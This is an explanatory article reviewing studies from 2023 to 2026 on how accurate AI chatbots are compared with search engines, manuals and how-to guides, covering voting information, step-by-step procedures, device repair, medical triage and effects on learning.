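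Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report on the test, includes an example in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website.

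The AI products failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

An earlier study, States United's *AI and Elections*, seems to contradict this one. It describes two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI. In autumn 2025, about 7% of Google's answers and 8% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error, and in January and February 2026 none did. This is partly because Google began to answer many election questions with links alone during the second round, and links alone contain no statements that could be wrong.

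The study also did not count incomplete answers as errors. In the second round, 89% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one candidate. The researchers asked about only three states and did not test Claude or Copilot, the two products that did worst in October.

A third study's figure is much higher because its measure was broader. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI tested four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers to questions about elections contained at least one factual error. The questions covered more than voting rules, and a long answer has more chances to contain a mistake than a date does.

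None of the three studies scored ordinary search results. A voter could instead check the state's election website, which is run by the officials who set or administer the deadlines. In the second round of its study, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned that site in only 39% of its answers, and Google's AI in 56% of its summaries. Both mentioned it much more often when asked for the nearest polling place, because they could not work that out without the voter's address and had to refer the voter to the official look-up tool.

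Relying on an AI answer alone is hardest to justify for local facts. A town's rubbish collection day or a clinic's opening hours may be on one maintained page and several outdated copies, and an AI summary may combine them. A search that leads to the maintained page is better.

### Badly framed questions

People often get a detail wrong in their questions, and a good answer corrects them. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on this by altering one detail in questions about real news stories. In one example, a report cited an organization's count that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the count to a different organization. The chatbots could choose from five answers or reply that there was not enough information.

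Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% when the questions contained a false detail. Grok 4 scored highest. GPT-5 scored lowest, close to random guessing, and accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so it often noticed the problem and still gave a wrong answer.

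Many users would find the chatbots better than these results suggest. The researchers asked each chatbot only 100 questions, all in English, and designed them to mislead. Someone who received the answer "53%" to the Project 2025 question would have learned the right number but kept a wrong belief about who had counted. But a mistake on another question would matter to anyone, because it asked about six survivors of an avalanche and the tempting answer described the nine people who had died.

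Chatbots did much better with false claims that were already well known. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, journalists and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested six chatbots in July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their supporters. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots clearly corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and all six did so for the monastery story.

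NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines. A page failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, while an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The standard was lenient for both, because a search page could pass with one sound link, whether or not anyone would have opened it, and an AI answer could pass with a caveat near the end. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not add a note of doubt until the sixth paragraph.

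The AI summaries did worse than the search results below them. Google's AI Overviews corrected most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still provided useful context and links.

The chatbots did better than earlier NewsGuard figures would have suggested. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Newer models may be one reason for the difference, but the two tests used different questions and scoring.

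The contrast with the altered BBC questions probably has a simpler explanation. NewsGuard had already published or prepared fact-checks of the propaganda stories, and other organizations often write about such claims too, so a chatbot can find corrections. Nobody publishes a correction when one person gets wrong which organization counted some policies, so a chatbot has to detect that mismatch without one.

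Some questions are too vague to have a single answer, and Kirsten and colleagues found that ordinary search results had an advantage on these. On the queries where the systems agreed least, including unfinished ones such as "when did Queen Elizabeth", ordinary Google results covered 67% of the relevant topics, compared with 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for the version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. Ten links can cover the queen's birth, coronation and death, so readers can choose the event they meant.

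AI answers to the same question can also change. When the researchers repeated a set of yes-or-no questions after five minutes, the answer changed in 9–27% of cases, depending on the system, even with the models set to vary their wording as little as possible. Asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews answered no, and five minutes later answered yes.

Many of the questions had no clear yes or no answer, and the top ten search results all agreed in only 16% of cases. Readers could see that disagreement on the results page, whereas the AI gave one answer at a time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington who commented on NPR's study but took part in neither study, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first reply because, in his experience, the second answer is usually better.

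## Can AI instructions replace manuals and how-to guides?

One mistake in a set of instructions can undermine the rest, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a chatbot gets one of fifteen unrelated dates wrong, the other fourteen are still useful. But if its guide to cleaning a washing machine's filter leaves out the step that drains the water, the reader floods the floor, even if every other step is correct.

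Small error rates therefore add up quickly. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For steps that are right 99% of the time:

5 steps: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

15 steps: 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86%

For a 15-step procedure to succeed 95% of the time, only about one step in 290 could be wrong.

The formula is a rough guide because real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two coffee machines may get several steps wrong in one answer, and those errors spoil fewer procedures than the same number spread across many answers. Some wrong steps are also harmless, because an owner who looks for a button that the machine lacks will usually stop. The arithmetic applies to human writers too, but a manufacturer can test its instructions on the machine before printing them.

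### Errors that stop the task

There is often more than one good way to do something, so counting every difference from a reference text would make AI instructions look worse than they are. In *How2Everything*, researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and two American universities count only critical failures, which are departures from a reference procedure that prevent the reader from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. These can include missing or unnecessary steps, contradictions and severe vagueness. A procedure fails if it has even one critical failure.

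One of their examples is the sale of a share in a jointly owned apartment. In the reference procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary, waits 30 days in case any of them wants to buy the share, and only then sells it to someone else. A model's version included the notary, the letter and the receipt, but skipped the 30-day wait and went straight to signing the transfer. A seller who did not already know about the waiting period would have no reason to suspect that a step was missing.

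Other cases depend more on the reader. The reference recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker calls for 15 minutes on high with the lid on, then two to three hours on low with the lid off. A model wrote only that the nuts should cook on low heat until the glaze thickened. The researchers count this as a critical failure, although an experienced cook might manage.

The researchers had a language model extract procedures of 5 to 15 steps from web pages, including pages on wikiHow and Instructables. They tested AI systems on 7,000 of these, 500 on each of 14 topics. Each system received the goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and had to write one short sentence per step. GPT-5 avoided critical failures in 68.0% of the procedures, Claude Opus 4.5 in 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.1%. All three models date from 2025.

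Longer procedures went wrong more often. For GPT-5, each extra step cut the odds that a procedure had no critical failure by about 15%. At that rate, a model with an 80% chance of getting a 5-step procedure right would have about a 43% chance with 15 steps. This drop is much steeper than in the calculation with 99% reliable steps, partly because longer procedures also tend to be harder.

The scores are better for comparing models than for predicting whether the instructions would work, because nobody carried them out. A small language model judged the instructions instead, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges 80.5% of the time. A different judge could change the results a lot. Of one set of procedures from a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, the researchers' own judge passed 38.5%, GPT-5 passed 32.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 20.1%.

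People also found the judging hard. In early trials, many either marked every difference from the reference procedure as critical or missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. The researchers had to rewrite the training materials and select judges with a qualification test. Ordinary readers have no such training and no reference procedure to compare with the answer.

The test also cannot show that AI instructions are worse than the how-to guides they might replace. The reference procedures came from such guides, so the researchers measured whether a model's version would work as well as a web page they assumed was right. They asked GPT-4.1 whether each reference would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6% of them. But they did not score a second human-written guide to the same task in the same way.

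The test's main limit for product manuals is that it excludes most of what they contain. The researchers removed procedures that depend on a specific product, organization or website, and those that involve screens and menus. Their reasons were sensible, since a judge cannot check such steps without the product and interfaces change. Descaling a Nespresso Vertuo Next, for instance, takes a sequence of button presses specific to that machine. Among the remaining topics, models did worse on electronics and industrial tasks than on cooking, even after the researchers allowed for length.

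### Writing steps and putting them in order

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is a newer test that includes phones and computers. It uses 6,885 wikiHow procedures in 81 categories, from crafts to Android phones. It adopts the idea of critical failures from *How2Everything*, but gives the models only the goal and lets them choose the number of steps. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, wrote plans without a critical failure for 92.1% of the tasks.

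The second test was much easier than the first, so the rise from GPT-5's 68.0% to 92.1% does not by itself show a year's progress. The open model Qwen3 32B scored 46.0% on the first test and 73.8% on the second, a gap of about 28 points, which is larger than the gap between the two OpenAI models. One reason the second test was easier is that its wikiHow procedures are short, with an average of 4.5 steps.

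Rahmani and colleagues also gave the models smaller exercises based on the same procedures. In one, the model had to choose a missing step from four options. In another, it had to find a step the researchers had swapped in from a different procedure in the same category. In a third, it had to put all the right steps in order after they had been shuffled.

| Model | Plans without a critical failure | Missing step chosen correctly | Wrong step found | Shuffled steps put in the reference order |
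|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 78.2% | 71.1% | 58.7% |
| Command A Reasoning | 82.0% | 43.9% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.8% | 30.5% | 57.3% | 48.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best at sorting, but it matched the reference order for only 63.0% of procedures, and for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its seemingly better performance at writing plans is largely explained by the scoring. A model writing its own plan can choose any order that works, and the judge accepts harmless differences, whereas the sorting exercise accepted only one order, even if two steps could safely be swapped. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to match the reference even for 13% of two-step procedures, and some of those pairs may well work in either order.

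The reference orders were not entirely reliable either. GPT-4.1 had edited the wikiHow procedures, removing steps it considered unnecessary and rearranging others. Three people compared 200 of the edited versions with the originals, but did not try the procedures out. A majority approved 81.5% of the edited versions and thought the rest had lost a necessary step, kept an unnecessary one or left the steps in a poor order. A model could be marked wrong for giving a workable order that differed from a faulty reference, so the 63.0% understates how often GPT-5.6 Sol found a workable order, by an unknown amount.

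When asked to spot a wrong step, even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, missed it in nearly three out of ten procedures. An AI that writes good instructions may therefore be a poor choice for checking a guide from another source.

The 92.1% score also needs some caution. The researchers tested their judge, another small language model, on 200 plans that people had also assessed. It passed 84.8% of the plans people considered sound, but also about a fifth of those they considered faulty. If it had passed GPT-5.6 Sol's plans at the same rates, even a flawless set would have scored only about 85%. The judge evidently passed this model's plans at a higher rate, perhaps because they were clearer or because good writing made their mistakes harder to see.

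On average, the models wrote sound plans for 67% of Android tasks and 68% of tasks in computers and electronics, almost exactly their average for all tasks. In one faulty plan, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, explained how to reach the right menu for blurring the background in a Zoom call but then gave steps for replacing it. Android and Zoom have huge numbers of users, and many websites explain them, so the result is weak evidence of how well models would explain a heating controller from a small manufacturer.

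To test the models on newer instructions, Rahmani and colleagues collected another 214 procedures from wikiHow articles created in 2026. After they matched the two sets for subject and length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.7 points lower for writing plans on the new articles. Every other model also scored lower on the new articles than on the earlier ones.

One possible reason is that the models had learned the older articles during training, but an experiment in *How2Everything* suggests that this is not the main one. A language model, Olmo 3 32B, was shown the source web pages for some of the test procedures up to ten times during training. It could then predict most of the wording of those pages, but its score on the procedures rose only from 33.3% to 37.9%. Another possible reason is that the new wikiHow tasks had shorter descriptions, which gave the models less information about what the reader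 wanted. Whatever the cause, scores on old and popular articles probably overstate how well a model would do with a new product.

Human guides also deserve some scepticism. Experts helped write 96% of the wikiHow articles used in the test, but only 59 of the 2,920 carried the site's "Tested" label, which means staff had physically performed the procedure. Replacing an untested human guide with an untested AI one may not make things worse. A manual from a manufacturer that has tried the steps on the product meets a higher standard.

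### Repair advice

Repairs are a harder test because a misplaced step can destroy something. For *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 Reddit questions about phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote a reference solution for each question, and a second group of experts checked the solutions. The researchers put the questions to six models in English and Bangla, without supplying a manual. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it safe or unsafe.

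GPT-5.4 did best. Its overall score, an average of the four measures on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.84 on data recovery in English. Phone repair was the hardest subject for nearly every model, and most models did worse in Bangla than in English.

The answers tended to look better than they were. On 63 English questions about phones that would not start properly, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.4 out of 5 for completeness but only 3.3 for correctness, where a 3 means partly accurate but missing important technical points. The judge was given the technician's solution only when scoring correctness. Like the judge when scoring completeness, a phone's owner has an answer that seems to cover everything and nothing to compare it with.

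Safety scores varied widely. The judge considered 88% of GPT-5.4's English answers on computer repair safe. On phone repair, it considered fewer than a quarter of the answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 safe, in either language. Claude's answers often lacked adequate warnings about batteries, liquid damage and invasive repairs. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended running disk repair tools before copying a failing drive, which could destroy the data the owner wanted to save.

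These safety scores probably make the models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. The researchers told them to answer in "one concise paragraph" and to work with the information given, which left little room for warnings and discouraged them from asking which phone the person has or whether the battery is swollen. The judge model also belonged to the same family as the winning model, and the researchers did not check its safety ratings against those of human experts. But all six models got the same instructions, so the instructions alone do not explain why some did so much worse than GPT-5.4.

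Many of the questions also involve problems that owner's manuals don't cover, such as circuit board faults that require soldering under a microscope. For those, the realistic alternative is a technician or an online forum. Rahman and colleagues found misleading and potentially unsafe suggestions in the Reddit discussions too. They gave the technicians the five most popular comments on each question as source material but did not score the comments, so the study does not show whether the AI's advice was better or worse than the forum's.

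Models can lack information that manufacturers keep to themselves. For example, the models often gave generic advice when Face ID, Apple's face recognition system, stopped working after a repair. Fixing it can require Apple's own tools, calibration procedures and documents. Rahman and colleagues suggest that such failures may reflect unequal access to technical knowledge as well as weak reasoning. A better model might not solve that problem, and neither would the owner's manual if the manufacturer left the procedure out.

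### Programming

Programmers were among the first to ask AI instead of looking things up. They had usually relied on the official documentation that a programming tool's makers maintain and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose activity has fallen since chatbots arrived.

Early comparisons with human answers raised doubts about the accuracy of AI answers. According to Rahman and colleagues, a 2023 study of GPT-3 by Hasan and colleagues found that AI answers to technical support questions were often shorter and easier to read, but that experts frequently preferred human answers for their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues also cite *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, a 2024 comparison of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow by Kabir and colleagues, as evidence that language models can give convincing but incorrect technical answers. Both studies are about models several generations old. They help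 explain why programmers were wary, but they are not a guide to the models of December 2026, which write most of the code at some leading AI companies.

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published up to December 2024. Most of the studies reported benefits, including faster development and less time spent searching for code. Their findings conflicted on whether AI made the code better or worse. Less searching shows that programmers found the AI's answers good enough to use, but not that the answers were more accurate than the documentation.

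AI now helps to write documentation as well as to replace it. In *Developers and Generative AI*, Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025 for developers' statements that they had used ChatGPT or Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Documentation was one of seven broad groups of tasks for which developers had used ChatGPT. The researchers could count only what developers chose to disclose, so they cannot say how common this is. Still, people who consult a project's own instructions instead of a chatbot may sometimes be reading AI-written text.

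Even if AI has replaced much of the looking-up in programming, it may not do the same for household tasks. A programmer can run a suggested command in a test copy of the program, read the error message and ask again within a minute, so many mistakes do little harm and one wrong step need not ruin the rest. A household mistake, such as putting the wrong acid in a coffee machine, can be impossible to undo.

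### Giving the AI the manual

General knowledge is not enough to operate some products. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in *CheckManual*, a paper on household robots. Anyone can work out how to use a hammer, but a microwave may have two identical knobs, one for temperature and one for time, and only the manufacturer decides which is which. A robot or chatbot that has not seen the manual has to guess.

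Long and colleagues created 1,107 manuals for 369 simulated appliances, with tasks of up to 18 steps. They used AI models to invent the functions of the controls, then had people check more than 2,200 of them. One error they mention is an oven knob with a setting of 500°C. The researchers relied on people to catch settings like this, which can look normal on the page but make no sense for cooking.

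They also studied 110 real manuals and found that much of the information is in the pictures. Lines connect each part to its name, close-ups show a door open and closed, and arrows show which way a lever moves. A system that retrieves only a manual's text can lose these visual details. It may find the instruction to turn a particular knob but be unable to show the owner where the knob is.

Tests with real manuals, including one with 904 questions about the manual for Samsung's S10 phone, measure whether a system can find a page or answer a question, but not whether it can complete a task. Copyright may be one obstacle to more ambitious tests. Long and colleagues point out that manufacturers own the manuals and that researchers need permission to use their contents.

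Having the right manual does not guarantee the right result. In *Tasks over Application Manuals* (September 2026), Soni, Murtaza and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of professional rulebooks and asked it to apply them to real cases. In 1,000 cases, it had to assign the correct diagnosis codes to a hospital discharge summary, using a guide, an index and a list of codes totalling more than 3,300 pages. In the other 200, it had to calculate the offence level that US federal judges use in sentencing.

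GPT-5 got the complete set of diagnosis codes right in at most 1% of cases, and the offence level in at most 15.5%. The average hospital case had nearly 13 codes, and one missing or extra code made the whole answer wrong, just as one wrong step can make a procedure fail. GPT-5 did better when codes were scored individually. In its best run for finding codes, it found 37% of the correct ones, and 59% of those it gave were right. Its most accurate sentencing method was off by an average of 2.3 levels.

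These are tasks for trained professionals, and Soni and colleagues did not measure how often professionals would have produced exactly the same answers. A dishwasher manual has far fewer rules, so we shouldn't expect an AI to fail 99% of the time with one. The researchers also did not run GPT-5 without the rulebooks, so we can't tell from the study how much the rulebooks helped.

Two of its findings are still relevant to ordinary manuals. The first is that how the AI gets the text affects its accuracy. On sentencing, GPT-5 was right 7.5% of the time when it received passages from a single search, and 15.5% of the time when it could look up sections itself, read them and decide where to go next. A chatbot that opens the manual and follows its cross-references may therefore do better than one that answers from the first few passages it finds.

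The second is that GPT-5 lost track of the whole task in 38 of the 50 failed attempts the researchers examined, usually because it chose a wrong term or rule early on and then reasoned consistently from it. The equivalent at home is following the steps for the wrong model of appliance. Nespresso's Vertuo Next and VertuoPlus have similar names but are different machines, and an AI that starts from the wrong machine's instructions can copy every step accurately and still mislead the owner. Giving the exact model name at the start is an easy way to reduce that risk.

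None of these studies compared an AI working from memory, an AI with the manual and a person reading the manual on the same tasks, so they cannot show how much the manual helps an AI or whether an AI with the manual does better than a careful reader. For a short household task with ordinary tools, a leading AI model of late 2026 can probably replace a typical how-to guide. For a specific product, the AI's general knowledge is a poor substitute for the manufacturer's instructions, and an owner who wants its help should give it the manual for that exact product model and ask which page each step comes from.

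## Do people get better results with a chatbot than with a search engine?

Most of the tests described so far gave an AI a complete question and graded its reply. In ordinary use, a person has to write the question and act on the answer. They may leave out an important detail, misread the reply, or stop checking answers after several good ones. These mistakes do not affect the AI's score, so only tests with real people can show whether a chatbot is more useful than a search engine.

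### Ten medical scenarios

The best measurement comes from medicine, though deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance is harder than a routine query. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten scenarios to test language models alone, people using those models, and people using their normal methods.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the web) or to a control group that could use whatever they would use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action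 for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when given the full text of the scenarios. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which means it named one in somewhat under half of cases.

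Some of the loss happened before the model gave a useful reply. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66–73% of conversations, well below what the models scored on their own. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Most of the loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people were not very good at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

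The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another conversation included part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. However, some participants noticed when a model had gone wrong and redirected it.

The trial may understate how much people leave out, because the participants had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't have. But someone who is actually ill may try harder than someone earning £2.25 for an online task.

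A test with simulated users would have missed much of the problem. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated users' scores on a scenario also did not predict how well real people did at naming conditions for it.

### Would newer models help?

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and real users. Newer models would probably choose the right course of action more often, but the 2024 models already identified nearly all the conditions when they had the full details. To help users name the right condition, a newer model would mainly have to get those details from them and answer more clearly.

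*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first of these problems the "preformulation gap". Medical tests of AI models usually provide a case that is already written up, whereas patients may not know which of their symptoms matter. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In an old study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based only on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

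Some 2026 models still answer without asking for missing details. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models would notice when the second half of the user's last message was removed. GPT-5.5 answered one cut-off request with a detailed three-month plan for mild postpartum depression and didn't mention that important information might be missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed that a message was incomplete but answered it anyway. Anthropic's Opus had no clear failure of this kind in 50 cases. GPT-5.5 also judged the replies, and it may have missed other failures, since in a comparison with human raters it had passed 16 of 50 replies that they considered inappropriate.

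Better design may help users as much as a better model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered through Google's health app to 5,960 US adults. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an AI agent that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about as safe as the chatbot's. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

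But people can feel prepared and still be wrong, and the trial had no group using a search engine. Much of the research on health chatbots has a similar weakness. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, studies of symptom checking have relied mainly on what people report about their views and use of chatbots.

### Faster, until the model is wrong

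Shopping questions are closer to routine queries. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the United States to choose, from each of five pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine based on Bing. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered each query separately and could not hold a conversation.

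People using the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four pairs, the AI users were right 95.3% of the time and the search users were right 92.3% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The fifth pair deliberately included a car that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search users.

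Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked it a single question about that pair, and 23 of those accepted a wrong answer. Most of the 23 had pasted the task's instructions into the query. The 11 who asked four or more questions all got correct figures and chose the right car. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was suspiciously small for such a large vehicle.

The AI users rated their tool's reliability about as highly as the search users rated theirs, so they seem not to have known anything had gone wrong. They also enjoyed the task more, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 among the search users. That preference may not carry over to AI answers in a search engine, since ProMarket reports that removing AI Overviews in a field experiment made no measurable difference to how people rated their searches.

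The researchers chose a question that the model was likely to get wrong, so the 47% figure does not estimate how often people go wrong with AI. It does allow a rough comparison of time saved and errors added. At the speeds in the experiment, 20 such questions would take 68 minutes with the search engine and 32 minutes with the AI. If one of the 20 were like the 4Runner question, the AI user would save 36 minutes and make about 0.5 more wrong choices on average. That trade is worthwhile for someone comparing cars out of curiosity, but not for someone about to buy one.

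GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. That is an improvement overall, but it also gives people less reason to check. In a second experiment, with 120 people, colouring the doubtful figures made users much more likely to ask again.

### Using both together

Many people use search and a chatbot for the same question. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, watched 22 people answer four yes-or-no health questions with a search engine on one side of the screen and a GPT-3.5 chatbot on the other. The chatbot did not cite sources. The participants, recruited mainly through the University of Regensburg in Germany, talked through what they were doing.

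People with both a search engine and a chatbot got 61.4% of 88 answers right. In an earlier study, people with only a search engine got 65% right on the same questions. The gap amounts to about three answers, and the two studies had different participants, so it is not evidence that adding the chatbot did harm.

The participants' own starting point is more revealing. Before they looked anything up, they got 56 of the 88 answers right, mostly by guessing. Afterwards they got 54 right. They had become much better at two questions and much worse at the other two:

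| Question | Correct answer | Right before looking it up | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do dental sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% |
| Do antioxidants help with female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% |
| Does traction help with low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% |

The correct answers come from reviews by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. People did well when the treatment worked and badly when it did not, perhaps because both websites and chatbots tend to explain how a treatment might help. With only four questions, this pattern could also be a coincidence. People's confidence rose on all four questions, and on the one about traction it rose from 2.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

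People were right 77% of the time when they used only the search engine, 76% when they used only the chatbot, and 47% when they used both on a question. They used both mainly on the two hard questions, so the lower figure does not show that using both is a mistake.

People who relied on the chatbot alone hardly ever checked what it told them. One said there was no way to verify an answer without a source, but then said they would trust it "100%". A participant checked the answer in only one of the 17 cases, by asking the chatbot which studies supported its claim, and ended up with the correct answer.

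Across all the questions, though, people who checked were no more likely to be right than people who did not. The most common check was whether a web page came from a reputable source, which takes little effort and cannot show whether the page is right.

### What people learn

People who look something up can get a correct answer, and they may also learn enough to manage without help next time. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots make that learning less likely.

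Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reported seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes one in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, researched it with either Google or ChatGPT, and wrote the friend advice. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original.

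In another experiment, 1,979 people received the same content, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary, and the summary still led to shallower advice. Worse information from ChatGPT therefore can't fully explain the difference. A third experiment produced the same pattern with Google's AI Overview in place of ChatGPT. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn more when they have to find the sources and fit them together themselves.

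According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 other people who did not know how the writers had done their research found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy. Adding links to the AI answers did not solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that when about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT with links, only about one in four opened any. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who commented on the research, thinks people could keep using chatbots and still get some of the benefits of searching by following the links or checking the facts.

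In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) followed people for longer. Participants spent at least 10 minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The researchers had the Google group switch off AI Overviews. On a test at the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 out of 17 and the Google group 12.9.

That difference was not statistically significant. If the two tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in Google's favour about 7% of the time, and a gap this large in either direction about 14% of the time. Each group started with 40 people, but only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished. Those who finished may not have been typical.

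On a question that involved reading a nutrition label, 95% of the Google group and 57% of the ChatGPT group were right. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label, which may explain the gap. The Google group also did better at comparing animal and plant protein, possibly because ChatGPT tended to suggest meat. But the researchers compared the groups on nine multiple-choice questions, so one of these two differences could easily be due to chance.

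The diaries also suggest that the ChatGPT users checked information less often. They mentioned checking something in 7 of 98 entries, while the Google users described 31 instances of checking in 140 entries.

A third study, *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), found no difference. In it, 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. They listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Search users added an average of 2.6 new arguments and chatbot users 2.8, and the two groups scored almost the same for the quality of their reasoning.

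Differences in topic and measurement help explain why these results seem to conflict. Most adults already know the main arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool, as the researchers acknowledge. People who have never grown vegetables have more to learn. A count of new arguments also includes points copied from a summary, while Melumad and Yun looked at how much thought and originality went into the advice. In the nutrition study, the clearest differences were on questions that required people to use what they had learned.

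Time may also be part of the explanation. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less time than the search users and learned less. In the school uniforms study, the chatbot users spent longer than the search users, an average of 479 seconds compared with 329, and learned about the same amount. Perhaps people learn roughly in proportion to the effort they make, and a chatbot usually lets them make less. Or the chatbot's long replies may simply have taken more time to read.

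Sample size also matters, since an experiment with 35 people can reliably detect only a large difference. Yu and colleagues designed theirs to find a moderate difference and could have missed a smaller one. Melumad and Yun had enough participants to detect differences that an individual might never notice. About 70% of Yu and colleagues' participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa and most had degrees, so their result may not apply everywhere. Melumad and Yun's participants had less reason to try hard because their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

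The studies make it likely that people learn somewhat less about an unfamiliar subject when they let a chatbot summarize it. They do not show that every question to a chatbot reduces learning.

### One fact or one repair

When someone wants a single fact, such as the date a bridge opened, a correct answer in a few seconds is better than the same answer after five minutes of reading, even if they would have learned some history along the way.

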